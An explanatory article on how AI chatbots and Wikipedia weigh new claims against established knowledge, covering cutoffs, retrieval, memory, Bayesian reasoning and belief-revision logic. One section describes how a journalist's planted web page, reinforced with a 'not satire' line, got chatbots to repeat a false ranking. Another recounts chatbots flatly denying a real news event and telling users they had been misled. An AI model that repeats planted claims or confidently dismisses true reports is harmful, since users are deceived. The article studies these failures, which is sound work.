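# Weighing recent claims against established knowledge in continually updated AI systems

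## What is a continually updated AI system, and how can it go wrong on recent claims?

A continually updated AI system keeps taking in new information after its developers have finished building it. The most familiar examples are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They answer partly from what they learned in training and partly from web pages they fetch while answering. Some also keep notes on their users or edit a team's documents.

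All of these systems encounter recent claims. A claim here means a single statement that can be true or false, such as "X is now the chief executive of Y", and a recent claim is one so new that people have had little time to check it. Its subject may be old, so a new paper on the Bronze Age also contains recent claims. Problems arise when a recent claim contradicts established knowledge, meaning claims that have survived checking by several independent parties over time. The system must then follow one or the other, or admit that the matter is open, often within seconds.

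### Where new information goes

New information can enter a system in four places, and how long a mistake lasts depends mostly on which of them it reaches.

A model's weights are the numbers that training sets, and they store what the model has learned. Training uses a huge collection of text that contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the specification page for a model that the company released on 1 September 2026, lists a "reliable" cutoff of June 2026. A reliable cutoff can be earlier than the end of the training data. For an older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the same page lists February 2025, whereas Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data. The model's knowledge of the five months in between is patchy, probably because people keep writing about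 an event long after it happens.

A false claim in the weights lasts as long as people use that model. Anthropic will not retire Fable 5.1 before September 2027, when its newest knowledge will be about fourteen months old. Developers can't simply delete the claim, because training spreads each fact over many numbers that also store other facts. They can train a new model on corrected text, try a targeted edit, which may damage related knowledge, or leave the weights alone and supply the correction when the model answers. Some researchers work on continual learning, changing the weights repeatedly as new material arrives. The big companies mostly update their weights by releasing new models with later cutoffs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for all four models in its October 2026 lineup.

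Between releases, the system gets news through retrieval, which means fetching documents from the web or a database and adding them to the context, the text the model can see when it answers. According to an OpenAI help page, web search is available on every ChatGPT plan and to people who have not signed in. ChatGPT "may" search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also start a search themselves. The newest models still depend on retrieval. For example, OpenAI's developer guide pairs GPT-6.2 Astra with a web search tool. A retrieved falsehood drops out of the context when the conversation ends, but the page stays on the web and the next search can bring it back. The problem therefore has to be fixed outside the model, either by the page's owner correcting the page or by the search service no longer returning it, and any copies need the same treatment.

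Many assistants also carry a memory from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT's began in April 2024 as a list of saved notes, which it mostly wrote when a user asked it to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the replacement, which the company began rolling out in June 2026. A background process now reads across past chats and rewrites the memory without waiting for a request. OpenAI built it partly because saved notes went stale. In OpenAI's example, the process later changes a note that a user is going to Singapore in July to say that the user went. This is a sensible inference, but it could create a false memory if the user cancelled the trip without mentioning it. Such a mistake affects one person's answers and can last for months, though the user can correct or dismiss the detail in the memory summary if they think to look. The software developer Manton Reece (2026) notes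 that Claude has "dreams" too, and that OpenAI's coding agent Codex keeps its memory in plain text files, which makes it easier to inspect.

Finally, a system may edit a knowledge base that other people share, such as a company wiki. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record the launch of Pages on 29 September 2026. Pages are documents that several people can work on together, each with their own ChatGPT, which can revise the documents on request. A related plugin takes meeting notes, saves them to the same shared workspace and lets users ask ChatGPT to update a project plan from them. It deletes the audio once the notes are ready, so a colleague who doubts a line cannot check it against the recording. A false claim in a shared document stays until somebody notices it. One edit can then correct the document, but it does not correct what readers and other AI systems have already copied.

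False claims can also spread between the four places. A chatbot can fetch a web page that contains a false claim, a user can paste the chatbot's answer into a shared document, and a later model can train on text that repeats the claim.

### Two errors, and why they pull against each other

A system can go wrong on recent claims by accepting false ones, such as unfounded rumours, or by rejecting accurate news.

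It is hard to accept fewer false claims without also rejecting more true ones. Suppose that 100 new claims contradict a system's records one day, and that 70 are true and 30 are false. Every claim has at least one report behind it. Forty of the true claims and five of the false ones already have a second report from an independent source, meaning one that did not get the claim from the first source or from a common origin. If the system accepts any claim with one report, it accepts all 70 true claims and all 30 false ones. If it requires two independent reports, it accepts only five false claims but rejects 30 true ones, some of which may be the biggest news of the day.

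The trade-off arises because true and false claims look alike in their first hours, so a rule that is merely stricter will shut out some of each. Better evidence, or better judgement of the evidence at hand, can reduce both errors together. The system might look for the original announcement, or wait a day for more reports, though during that day it gives no answer or an outdated one. Labelling the claim as unconfirmed avoids wrongly accepting or rejecting it, but leaves the reader without a definite answer.

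### A true claim rejected: the capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, United States forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before nine that morning, Eastern time, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. It used the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because most people use those, and also tested Perplexity, an AI search service that advertises real-time answers. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes Wired's account of the test.

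ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." It said Maduro was still in power and blamed the user's supposed confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity answered much the same way, adding that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025". Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

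Both wrong answers are based on the mistaken inference that the raid didn't happen because the training data contains no report of it. Data that ends before January 2026 would contain no report whether or not the raid took place. A system trained on such data could fairly have said "I have no information on this", but it had no grounds for a denial.

Wired attributed the failure to the knowledge cutoff, which was September 2024 for the ChatGPT version in the test, and called the result expected behaviour. Marcus similarly said that language models on their own are stuck at the time of their training. When he tried ChatGPT a couple of hours later, the problem seemed to have gone, and he supposed that OpenAI's staff had patched it.

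The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed. It put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, and this time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the cutoff alone cannot explain the difference. Search had also been available to everyone, without registration, since 5 February 2025, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024). The Tow Center explains that searching costs money and takes time, so an automatic routing step decides whether to search for each question. In its account, that step failed to trigger a search on the morning of the raid. Companies do not disclose how the routing works.

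The Tow Center's argument is more convincing. The old cutoff explains the content of the wrong answer, but only the lack of a search explains why the error wasn't corrected. Routing that varies between attempts could also explain what Marcus saw, even if nobody had patched the system, but neither he nor the Tow Center could inspect it to check.

Perplexity gave Wired a more specific reason, saying its system had flagged the question as likely fraud. The Tow Center took this to mean that the question got less computing effort and perhaps an answer from outdated data. If so, the trade-off occurred in a real product, where a guard against dubious questions helped lead the system to deny something true. The Tow Center was also troubled by the tone of the replies. Besides leaving users uninformed, they told people who had the facts right that someone had misled them.

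Asking each chatbot one question on one morning shows that the error happens, but not how often. The controlled experiments discussed later are a better source for error rates.

GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models of October 2026 have cutoffs several months after the raid, so the Maduro question no longer tests how they handle recent news. OpenAI also began rolling out a different model, GPT-6 Luna, to free ChatGPT users on 8 October. GPT-6 can start answering before it has finished using its tools and then add what it finds, so a hurried reader might see only the part written before the search results arrived. But the arrangement that failed in January is still in place. The models' training data ends months before the present, and ChatGPT decides in most cases whether to search. A fair repeat of Wired's test would need an event that was a few hours old.

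### A false claim accepted: the hot dog champion

A system can also make the opposite error and accept a false new claim, and a single web page can be enough to cause it. Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, had heard that companies were steering chatbot answers by publishing articles about themselves, and in 2026 he tried it. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he describes posting an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. The article cited a South Dakota contest that never took place and ranked Germain first, ahead of some real reporters who had agreed to appear and some invented ones. Within 24 hours, Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact.

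Futurism reports that the page did not mislead Claude. The chatbots that did repeat its claims sometimes added that it might be a joke, so Germain inserted a line stating that the article was not satire. After that, they treated it more seriously. But the line was worthless as evidence, because it came from the same author on the same page, and a hoaxer can write it as easily as an honest person can.

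Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody had searched for competitive eating among journalists, so a single page could dominate the results. A chatbot that fetched documents on the subject would find Germain's article and no other sources to check it against. The same trick would be much less likely to work on the name of the president of France, but plenty of commercial questions have nearly as little coverage as Germain's topic. He cites a study in which ChatGPT, asked for the best product of some kind, relied about 44 percent of the time on a blog post from a company that had ranked itself first. He also found health information that came from a fake study a company had put online.

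Across the two episodes, ChatGPT made both errors, Google's systems made only the second, and Claude made neither. Single trials are weak evidence for ranking products, but these suggest that the trade-off is not equally strict for every system, and that some of the difference comes from whether a system searches and how it weighs what it finds.

### Recent and unverified are different things

Both claims were only hours old when they first reached chatbots, but the support for them differed greatly. Marcus notes that reputable news organisations had already reported the capture by the time Wired asked its question. The hot dog ranking had one author and no other support. A system that weighed claims by age alone would have had to treat the two the same way.

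Age can also make a claim look more reliable than it is. A claim may be old because it has survived many checks or because nobody cared enough to check it, and years of copying can make an unchecked claim look well tested. Something similar began to happen to Germain's ranking within weeks. After he exposed his own hoax on the BBC's website, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article that put her first in a later contest, in Paris, but the chatbot still named Germain. He thinks the main reason is that more pages mentioned his claim by then, including the BBC article that had called it false.

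## How much should a new report change a belief?

Age could not separate the capture of Nicolás Maduro from the hot dog ranking, but a system could have told them apart by how probable each claim was beforehand and how strongly the reports favoured it. Bayes' rule, which carries the name of the eighteenth-century minister and mathematician Thomas Bayes, combines these two quantities. Its most convenient form uses odds:

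posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 1 in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999. The prior is the probability before the new evidence, and the posterior is the probability after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a website would publish a certain kind of story in 80 of 100 cases where it was true, and in 4 of 100 where it was false, its report has a ratio of 20. A ratio below 1 counts against the claim, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing. The Caracas raid's absence from ChatGPT's training data had a ratio of 1 because it was equally likely whether or not the raid happened.

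A head of government who serves for about three years has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving office on any given day. If the website reports that a prime minister resigned this morning, the odds rise 20-fold, from 1:999 to 20:999, which is a probability of about 2%. A second independent report with the same ratio raises the odds to 400:999, or 29%, and a third raises them to 8,000:999, or 89%.

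The first of those figures is low because a ratio of 20 is weaker than it sounds. Over a thousand mornings, this website would publish about 40 false resignation stories and at most one true one, which would make it notorious. A national broadcaster almost never announces a resignation that has not happened, so its ratio for this kind of story is presumably in the thousands, and one report from it may be enough.

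### Copies and common origins

Multiplying the ratios is valid only when the sources are independent. If two other websites rewrite whatever the first one publishes, their articles will appear whether or not the prime minister has resigned. Each has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 2%. A system that counted three articles and multiplied would reach 89% on the same evidence. (Wikipedia's editors have their own rule for counting sources, which comes up in the next section.)

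Sources can also share an error without copying each other. If three reporters phone the same spokesperson and report the same claim, the spokesperson almost certainly made it, but the three reports support the claim no more than the spokesperson's statement does alone. Finding out where each outlet got the story often helps more than finding a fourth outlet.

Repetition can sometimes add support, though. In *When experts disagree* (2023), Coady rejects a principle about non-independent opinions that the philosopher Alvin Goldman had used, and argues that its failure matters for how we think about rumours. A repeated story can gain support from the judgement of the person repeating it. Suppose an editor publishes 90% of the true stories they receive and 60% of the false ones. A true story is then 1.5 times as likely to be published as a false one, so publication raises the probability of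 the resignation story from 2% to about 3%. This small gain depends on the editor rejecting some stories.

An anonymous essay of 1699, possibly by George Hooper and reprinted in John Earman's *Hume's Abject Failure*, gives a simple rule for combining the reports of witnesses who agree. If one reporter provides five sixths of certainty, a second provides five sixths of what is still missing, for a total of 35/36, and a third brings it to 215/216. The rule leaves out the prior probability of the event, so it gives the same answer for a ship's arrival as for a resurrection. It also implies that ten reporters who each provide half of certainty would together provide 1023/1024 of it. But if "half" means that each is right half the time about a yes-or-no question, their agreement provides no evidence.

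### Facts that change

So far the prior has come from how often an event happens. For a fact that a system already stores, it also depends on mutability, meaning how likely that kind of fact is to change over time. If a fact changes at a constant rate λ, the chance that it has changed by time t after the last check is

1 − e^(−λt)

where e is about 2.718. Take a footballer in a league where players stay at a club for three years on average, so that λ is one third per year. If the system last checked his club 18 months ago, λt is 0.5 and the chance that he has left is 39%. One report of his departure, with a likelihood ratio of 20, raises that to 93%.

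Suppose an equally good source contradicts the player's recorded birthplace. Birthplaces do not change, so the report can be right only if the record was wrong all along. If the chance of that was 0.5% beforehand, the report raises it to 9%. The table shows how the same reports affect all three examples.

| Claim | Before any report | One report | Two independent reports | Three independent reports |
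|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prime minister resigned this morning | 0.1% | 2% | 29% | 89% |
| The recorded birthplace is wrong | 0.5% | 9% | 67% | 98% |
| The player has left his club | 39% | 93% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

A system should therefore revise some stored facts quickly and others slowly. A later section covers whether AI models do this.

To use the formula, developers need a value for λ. *HALO* (2025), a method for filtering outdated facts out of databases, estimates it from the average interval between past updates and expresses it as a half-life, the time in which a fact loses half its validity. The footballer's club would have a half-life of about 2.1 years. *Springdrift* (2026), a system for running AI agents, uses a cruder rule: by default, it halves its confidence in every stored fact every 30 days, though it keeps the original score. After a year without a fresh check, a birthplace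 would have about 0.02% of its original confidence. When two stored values conflict, the system keeps the one with higher confidence. If it compares the decayed scores, a rumour stored today at 0.3 would displace a birthplace stored at 0.99 52 days ago.

Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, followed 11,157 recorded values through the revision histories of 107 Wikipedia articles to measure how much their lifetimes differ. Entries in the summary boxes beside articles had a median lifetime of ten years, compared with 43 days for opening sentences. Some of that difference probably comes from editors rewording sentences, because Karhade counted a value as replaced whenever the new text differed enough from the old.

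Karhade also tested the effect on search, using simulated data. On a ranking score from 0 to 1, ignoring the age of facts scored 0.274, and applying one decay rate to everything scored 0.015. Fitting separate rates scored 0.260, slightly below ignoring age, though it put a few more current facts among the top five results. These results show the harm from a single rate much more clearly than any benefit from separate rates.

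The same study gives a reason to doubt the formula's constant rate. In nearly every group of facts where Karhade saw replacements, the facts that had lasted longest were the least likely to be replaced. The exception was chemotherapy drugs in simulated patient records, probably because those treatments follow fixed schedules. With a constant rate, the system needs only the time since the last check, but with a falling rate it also needs to know how long the fact had held before that. Suppose players still stay three years on average, but departures follow a Weibull distribution with a shape parameter of 0.5, one of the curves Karhade uses. Eighteen months after the check, the chance of having left is 63% for a player who had just signed at the time of the check and 21% for one who had already been there for six years. Real football may be closer to the chemotherapy case, since contracts have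 end dates.

### Hume, Price and the lottery

In his essay "Of Miracles" (1748), published before Bayes' rule, David Hume said that we trust witnesses because experience shows that they are usually right. But when they report something that experience shows hardly ever happens, our experience of witnesses supports the report and our experience of such events counts against it. He proposed to weigh one improbability against the other and "always reject the greater miracle". Applied to ordinary news, his maxim is to believe a report only if the source is less likely to be wrong than the event was to happen.

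Hume's maxim works well for some cases. In *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'* (2025), the philosopher Peter Millican describes a test for a genetic condition that one person in a million has. The test is right 99.9% of the time, both for people who have the condition and for people who don't. A false result is far more probable than the condition, so Hume would disbelieve a positive result. He would be right to, because only about one positive result in 1,002 is correct.

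Richard Price, a minister and mathematician, replied to Hume in a dissertation that Earman also reprints. He pointed out that any particular lottery result is very improbable, yet the most ordinary report is enough to convince us of it. He also imagined a newspaper that reports only uncommon events and is right two times out of three. If it reports nine, such as a man living to a hundred or a woman giving birth to triplets, a reader who followed Hume would reject them all, even though by assumption six are true.

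Millican combines the newspaper and the lottery in one example. A lottery has 1,000 tickets, and a slightly careless clerk at the local newspaper gets the winning number right 99% of the time. If the newspaper reports that ticket 718 has won, the ticket's holder can be 99% sure of having won. The chance of a true report of 718 is 0.1% × 99%, or 0.099%. The chance of a false report of 718 is only 99.9% × 1% × 1/999, or 0.001%, because a mistake could produce any of 999 wrong numbers. Hume's maxim leads to the absurd conclusion that the holder should not believe the report, because a 1% chance of error is greater than a 0.1% chance of winning.

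The two cases differ in how probable that exact report would be if it were false. Every error the genetic test makes on a healthy person is a false positive. The clerk's errors are spread over 999 numbers, so very few of them produce the number in question. The likelihood ratio is therefore 999 for the test and about 99,000 for the lottery report, even though the clerk errs ten times as often.

Price overstated his point when he claimed that if a witness who is right nine times out of ten reports a black ball, the probability that the ball is black is 9/10, whether the heap held 33 black balls and 67 white ones or a single black ball and 99 white ones. With only two colours, a witness who mistakes a white ball must call it black, so in the second heap the probability is about 8%. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace correctly worked out how this differs from a case with many possible wrong answers.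 If a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten announces that number 79 was drawn from an urn of a thousand numbers, the probability that it was drawn is 9/10. If the same witness announces that the one white ball was drawn from an urn with 999 black ones, the probability is 9/1008, which is under 1%.

Laplace then supposed that the witness had bet on number 79, and so would name it in one lie out of nine. The probability that 79 came out falls from 90% to 7.5%, even though the witness lies no more often. Price had noticed the same effect without calculating it. He wrote that we readily believe that number 1500 was the first drawn but hesitate over number 1, which is just as probable but makes a better story. Friends who have bet on a number will also doubt a report that it won if it comes from a man who knows of the bet, but believe the same report from a stranger who doesn't know.

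Thomas Germain's hot dog ranking had the same problem as the witness with a bet. A false ranking was far more likely to put the page's author first than any other journalist. By contrast, a dull and specific report, such as the appointment of an unknown person as deputy finance director of a regional bank, deserves more belief than its low prior suggests, since few people would have a reason to invent that name. A report that a famous actor has died deserves less, because hoaxers choose famous actors.

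Millican repairs Hume's maxim so that a report makes an improbable event more likely than not to have happened only if a false report of that particular event would be even less probable than the event. He accepts that this version is less ambitious than Hume's, because nobody can apply it without asking how often people falsely report that sort of thing. For an AI system, this means that a single reliability score per source is too coarse, since the same newspaper can be excellent on election results and poor on transfer rumours.

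### Why surprising news is less reliable

Hume thought some false reports are so common because people enjoy telling news and being the first to tell it. His example was marriage rumours in country places, where neighbours say that two young people of similar station will marry if they have met even twice. Sensible people, he wrote, ignore such rumours until they have better evidence.

Choosing news for its surprise lowers the average prior of the reported claims, which a careful reader can allow for. It also weakens the evidence for each claim, which is harder to notice. Suppose a scientific test always detects a real effect and gives a false alarm 5% of the time, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 20. Twenty teams use it to look for a link between a food and a disease. If there is no link, the chance that at least one team gets a false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If newspapers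 print whichever positive result turns up and ignore the other nineteen results, a story about the link has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. The effect is extreme on social media, where millions of people post. Somebody will claim on almost any day that a given celebrity has died, so the fact that someone posted it has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

In *Why Most Biomedical Findings Echoed by Newspapers Turn Out to be False*, Gonon, Konsman and colleagues (2012) identified 47 scientific publications on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from the 1990s that 347 newspaper articles had soon covered. They then traced later research, up to 2011, on the ten that received the most coverage. *Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies* summarizes the result: newspapers preferred initial findings, most of which later studies refuted or greatly weakened, and almost never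 told readers when this happened. A larger study by Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues (2017), *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers*, covered psychiatry, neurology and four bodily diseases. Newspapers had reported on 156 of its 4,723 individual studies, but on only 5 of the 306 meta-analyses that pooled them.

These figures do not apply to a claim such as "the prime minister has resigned", which reporters can check in an afternoon. But for findings that take years to test, a system should give little weight to the lack of a later article saying the finding was wrong. If newspapers almost never print such articles, their absence is nearly as likely for a false finding as for a true one.

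### Must a system accept what it hears?

Many databases store plain statements without probabilities. Logicians have studied since the 1980s how such a collection should change when a new statement contradicts it. The dominant approach is the AGM model, which takes its name from the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, the model represents beliefs as a set K that contains everything that follows logically from its members. Revising K by a new statement p takes two steps. The first removes just enough from K that it no longer implies "not p", and the second adds p together with its consequences:

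K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

When beliefs have to be removed, the less "entrenched" ones go first, so a law of nature normally outlasts a single observation. But entrenchment only determines which old beliefs are removed. It cannot exclude the new one, because the model includes a postulate called success, which requires the revised set to contain p. An AGM system that read Germain's page would have to believe it, and if the next page denied the ranking, the system would have to believe the denial.

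The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls success, which requires that new information always be accepted, the most controversial of the six basic postulates for revision. That requirement is reasonable if somebody has already checked the inputs, since the only task left is to work out which other beliefs must change, but a system that reads the open web has to check them itself.

Several models drop the postulate, and Hansson (1999) reviewed the field in *A Survey of non-Prioritized Belief Revision*. "Non-prioritized" means that new information does not automatically outrank old. In Makinson's screened revision, the system protects a set of core beliefs and accepts a new statement only if it is consistent with them. In credibility-limited revision, which Hansson and colleagues developed, the system revises its beliefs normally if the input belongs to a set of credible statements, and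 otherwise leaves them unchanged. *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces* (2024) calls this condition "relative success".

Protecting core beliefs makes sense for arithmetic but is dangerous for anything that can change. A core belief behaves like a claim with a probability of exactly 1, which no evidence can lower under Bayes' rule. A system with "Maduro is president of Venezuela" as a core belief would have kept rejecting reports of the raid, however many it received.

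In another version, selective revision, a system can accept part of a message, for instance that a minister has resigned but not that bribery was the reason. *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (Garapa, Fermé and Reis, 2023) adds a middle level of credibility. When a new statement falls at that level, the system gives up the old belief that contradicts it but doesn't adopt the new one. After one moderately credible report that the footballer has left his club, the system would stop saying that he plays there but would not say that he has left.

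Booth and Varzinczak (2026), in *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, consider claims that become believable only with an explanation. Their example is "My five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles today". A sensible listener withholds judgment, then accepts the claim on learning that the king visited a local school. Many credibility-limited models cannot represent this because they require everything a credible statement implies to be credible too. In those models, if "the king visited the school and had lunch with my nephew" is credible, the lunch alone must have been credible from the start. Booth and Varzinczak drop that requirement.

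In probability theory, by contrast, the longer story can never be more probable than the lunch alone. Evidence of the school visit would make the lunch much more probable, but the visit needs evidence of its own. If the nephew's uncle supplied the whole story, the visit would add little support for the lunch.

Revision, where the old belief was wrong, also differs from update, where the world has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a table that holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. If we learn that the table holds a book, it follows that there is no magazine. If we learn instead that someone has just put a book there, the magazine may be there too. One way to handle the difference is to attach a time to every statement. When the footballer moves, the record that he played for his old club last season remains true, so a system should keep it and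 add an end date. A birthplace that turns out to be wrong was never true, so adding an end date would preserve the mistake.

### When to record a claim, and when to wait

None of these logics settles which statements are credible enough to accept. Probabilities can, once someone has put a cost on each kind of error. Let p be the probability that a claim is true. Recording it risks a false entry, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false entry. Leaving it out risks a missed truth, with an expected cost of p × the cost of a missed truth. Recording is the better choice when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

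p > cost of a false entry / (cost of a false entry + cost of a missed truth)

If accepting a false report is as bad as rejecting a true one, the system should accept a report that is more than 50% likely to be true. If accepting a false report is nine times as bad, as it might be for an accusation against a living person, the threshold is 90%. If missing a real flood is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, the system should relay a flood warning that is more than 10% likely to be true.

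A claim that passes the threshold is still uncertain, and a system should not treat it as certain. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, "ticket 1 will lose" passes a 99% threshold, as does the same statement about every other ticket. A system that recorded all 1,000 statements and drew their logical consequences, as the AGM model requires, would conclude that no ticket will win. It is safer to record each claim with its probability.

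A system can also wait. Suppose that a false entry does 9 units of harm, a missed truth does 1, and waiting a day does 0.3 but will settle the matter. The footballer's departure is 93% likely, which is above the 90% threshold for recording it. The expected harm is about 0.64 if the system records it now and 0.93 if it leaves it out, so waiting is better than either. With these values, the system should leave out claims below 30%, record those above about 97%, and wait on everything in between. Waiting helps most at the 90% threshold, where it prevents up to 0.9 units of expected harm. If the delay does more harm than that, the system should always decide at once.

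Waiting a day rarely settles a matter completely, and it is worthwhile only if new evidence could change the decision. After one report, the resignation story has a 2% probability of being true. A second report from a similar source would raise that to 29%, and a third to 89%, still just below a 90% threshold. Waiting for one more such report would therefore be pointless, but it would make sense to wait for the prime minister's office to comment.

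The lack of a second report is also evidence. In the previous section's example of 100 conflicting claims, 40 of the 70 true ones and 5 of the 30 false ones had a second independent report. A second report therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 3.4 and raises the probability that a claim is true from 70% to 89%. The lack of one has a ratio of about 0.5 and lowers the probability to 55%. With a threshold of 80%, no claim would pass before the system looked for a second report, and 45 would pass afterwards.

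### Nobody knows the likelihood ratios

An obvious objection is that all these numbers are invented, since no newsroom publishes the probability that it would report a resignation that had not happened. Laplace conceded the difficulty at the start of his chapter on testimony, in the translation that Earman reprints. He wrote that it is often impossible to judge how truthful witnesses are, but that a well-made approximation is still better than "the most specious reasonings". This is a fair but partial answer, because a system that accepts or rejects a claim acts as if it had a ratio, even if nobody wrote one down.

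A rough range for the source's ratio is often enough. If the ratio is between 5 and 50, the report that the birthplace is wrong ends up with a probability between 2% and 20%, and a system with a 90% threshold should reject it across that range. The footballer's departure ends up between 76% and 97%, so whether the system accepts it depends on where in the range the ratio falls. It also helps to calculate the ratio each claim would need to reach 90%, which is about 14 for the departure, 1,800 for the birthplace correction and 9,000 for the resignation. A gossip site's ratio is clearly below 9,000, even though nobody can say whether it is 15 or 25.

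Developers can also estimate ratios by taking claims from a year ago whose truth is now known and counting how often each kind of source reported the true ones and the false ones, as in the example of the 100 claims. This works best for common claims, such as transfers and appointments, and badly for rare events. A source's past record is also a poor guide once somebody has a reason to exploit it.

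The objection is much stronger when a system combines several reports, because errors in the ratios multiply. Three independent reports with a ratio of 20 raised the probability of the resignation to 89%. If the true ratio is 10, the same reports raise it only to 50%. Wrongly treating reports as independent does even more damage, since it can turn 2% into 89%. Developers who can improve only one of their estimates should probably choose the one about where the reports came from.

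The prior can also be wrong. Hume wrote of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost, and thought he "reasoned justly" because he had never experienced anything like it. Price told a similar story about a king of Siam who would not believe what cold does to water in Europe, but blamed the king's ignorance. One traveller's tale may not have been enough to convince someone who had never seen ice. But both rulers knew only hot countries, so their experience was weak evidence about colder places. Their priors should have been low, but not close to zero. A model whose training data ends in June is in a similar position when it reads the news in December.

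## How does Wikipedia handle breaking news and new research?

Volunteers write Wikipedia, and almost anyone can edit it. Like an AI system, its editors must decide how to weigh a new claim against established knowledge. In January 2026, 575 people made 3,058 changes to its article on the Caracas airstrikes, according to Inside Story (2026). They worked from rules about sources rather than likelihood ratios, and editors have argued over those rules for most of Wikipedia's twenty-five years. Editors should normally follow Wikipedia's policies and guidelines. Its essays give advice from individual contributors, though some describe widespread habits.

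### Claims about events

Any statement that a reader might challenge needs a citation to a reliable published source, so an editor who felt an earthquake cannot cite the experience. The 2024 wording of the guideline on reliable sources gives early news reports as one example of sources that are "too new to use". Editors should wait a day or two before adding details of an event, so that journalists can check claims and investigators can make official announcements. The announcements are probably the better reason to wait, since in the resignation example a statement from the prime minister's office could have changed the decision, but one more report of the same kind would not have.

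The advice covers the details of an event, and editors can record the event itself much sooner. In May 2022 Jason Moore, an editor in Oregon, saw headlines about a supermarket shooting in Buffalo and published a one-sentence article giving the date, place and death toll. As Kelly (2022) reports in *Meet the Wikipedia editor who published the Buffalo shooting entry*, 223 editors made 1,071 edits to it within a week. A stricter editor would have left out the toll, since these figures often change in the first hours.

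After a mass shooting, the guideline advises editors to be especially sceptical of early reports of additional attackers, coordinated plans and bomb threats. Wikipedia's essay *Don't jump the gun* lists several cases. In 2016, news organisations repeated a police announcement that there were two snipers in Dallas and circulated a picture of an innocent man. In 2017, the media described an attack in Manila as terrorism by several gunmen, but it was a robbery by one. Both mistakes exaggerated the number of attackers. A list of doubtful kinds of claim can catch such errors, which a single reliability score for each outlet would miss. The Dallas case also shows a weakness in the advice to wait for officials, because the police made the initial mistake.

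Editors can sometimes report who made a claim without deciding whether it is true. Under the essay's guidance, if an armed group says it carried out an attack, an article can report that statement. But editors should not list the group as the attacker in the summary box, which has no room to explain that this is the group's own claim.

The essay also criticises the many editors who recorded the musician Prince's death in his article in 2016 before reliable sources had reported it. They were right, but social media posts also announce the deaths of celebrities who are still alive, so one lucky guess does not justify adding unconfirmed deaths to articles.

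Editors count a news agency's story as one source, however many newspapers print it. Wikipedia's list of frequently discussed sources rates Agence France-Presse reports as the agency's own work wherever they appear. An article that barely changes a press release counts as the press release. Counting sources this way has the same effect as giving each copy a likelihood ratio of 1. Editors could still miss that separately written stories rely on the same spokesperson, so the guideline also recommends looking for sources that checked the claim independently. Newspapers sometimes copy from Wikipedia, so a citation can lead back to the article it supports, a problem that a later section covers.

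The strictest rule protects living people. Editors must immediately remove a contentious claim about a living person if it has no source or a poor one, even if the claim is flattering. They should not wait for a discussion or move the claim to the article's discussion page. In the previous section's terms, Wikipedia sets a high threshold for these claims because it treats a false entry about a person as much worse than a missing truth.

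These rules would have kept out Thomas Germain's hot dog ranking. Editors may not use a personal website as a source about other living people, and the ranking named other reporters. They may use such a site for facts about its author, but only if the claim is neither exceptional nor unduly self-serving. An editor could have rejected the page on those grounds without checking whether the South Dakota contest took place.

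### Claims from new research

Under the guideline, a study may also be too new a source if it claims to overturn a long-standing consensus or announces a discovery. Editors may do better to wait until other researchers have tried to replicate the result or reviewed its methods. They should treat any isolated study as tentative and generally not cite it if a review article or textbook covers the same topic. A separate policy requires exceptional sources for exceptional claims, which is a rough way of taking their prior probability into account.

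Wikipedia treats preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, like blog posts. Editors may occasionally cite one by an established expert whose earlier work on the subject appeared in reliable, independent publications. They can also link to a preprint as a free copy of a paper that a journal later published. Because the rule depends on where a paper appeared and who wrote it, a preprint gets no special treatment even if any reader could verify its result.

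Medical claims need stronger sources, and preprints never qualify. The best sources are systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the studies on a question, along with standard textbooks and the guidelines of recognised expert bodies. Newer sources are generally better, so a review from this year should normally replace one from ten years ago, but a single new trial should not replace either review.

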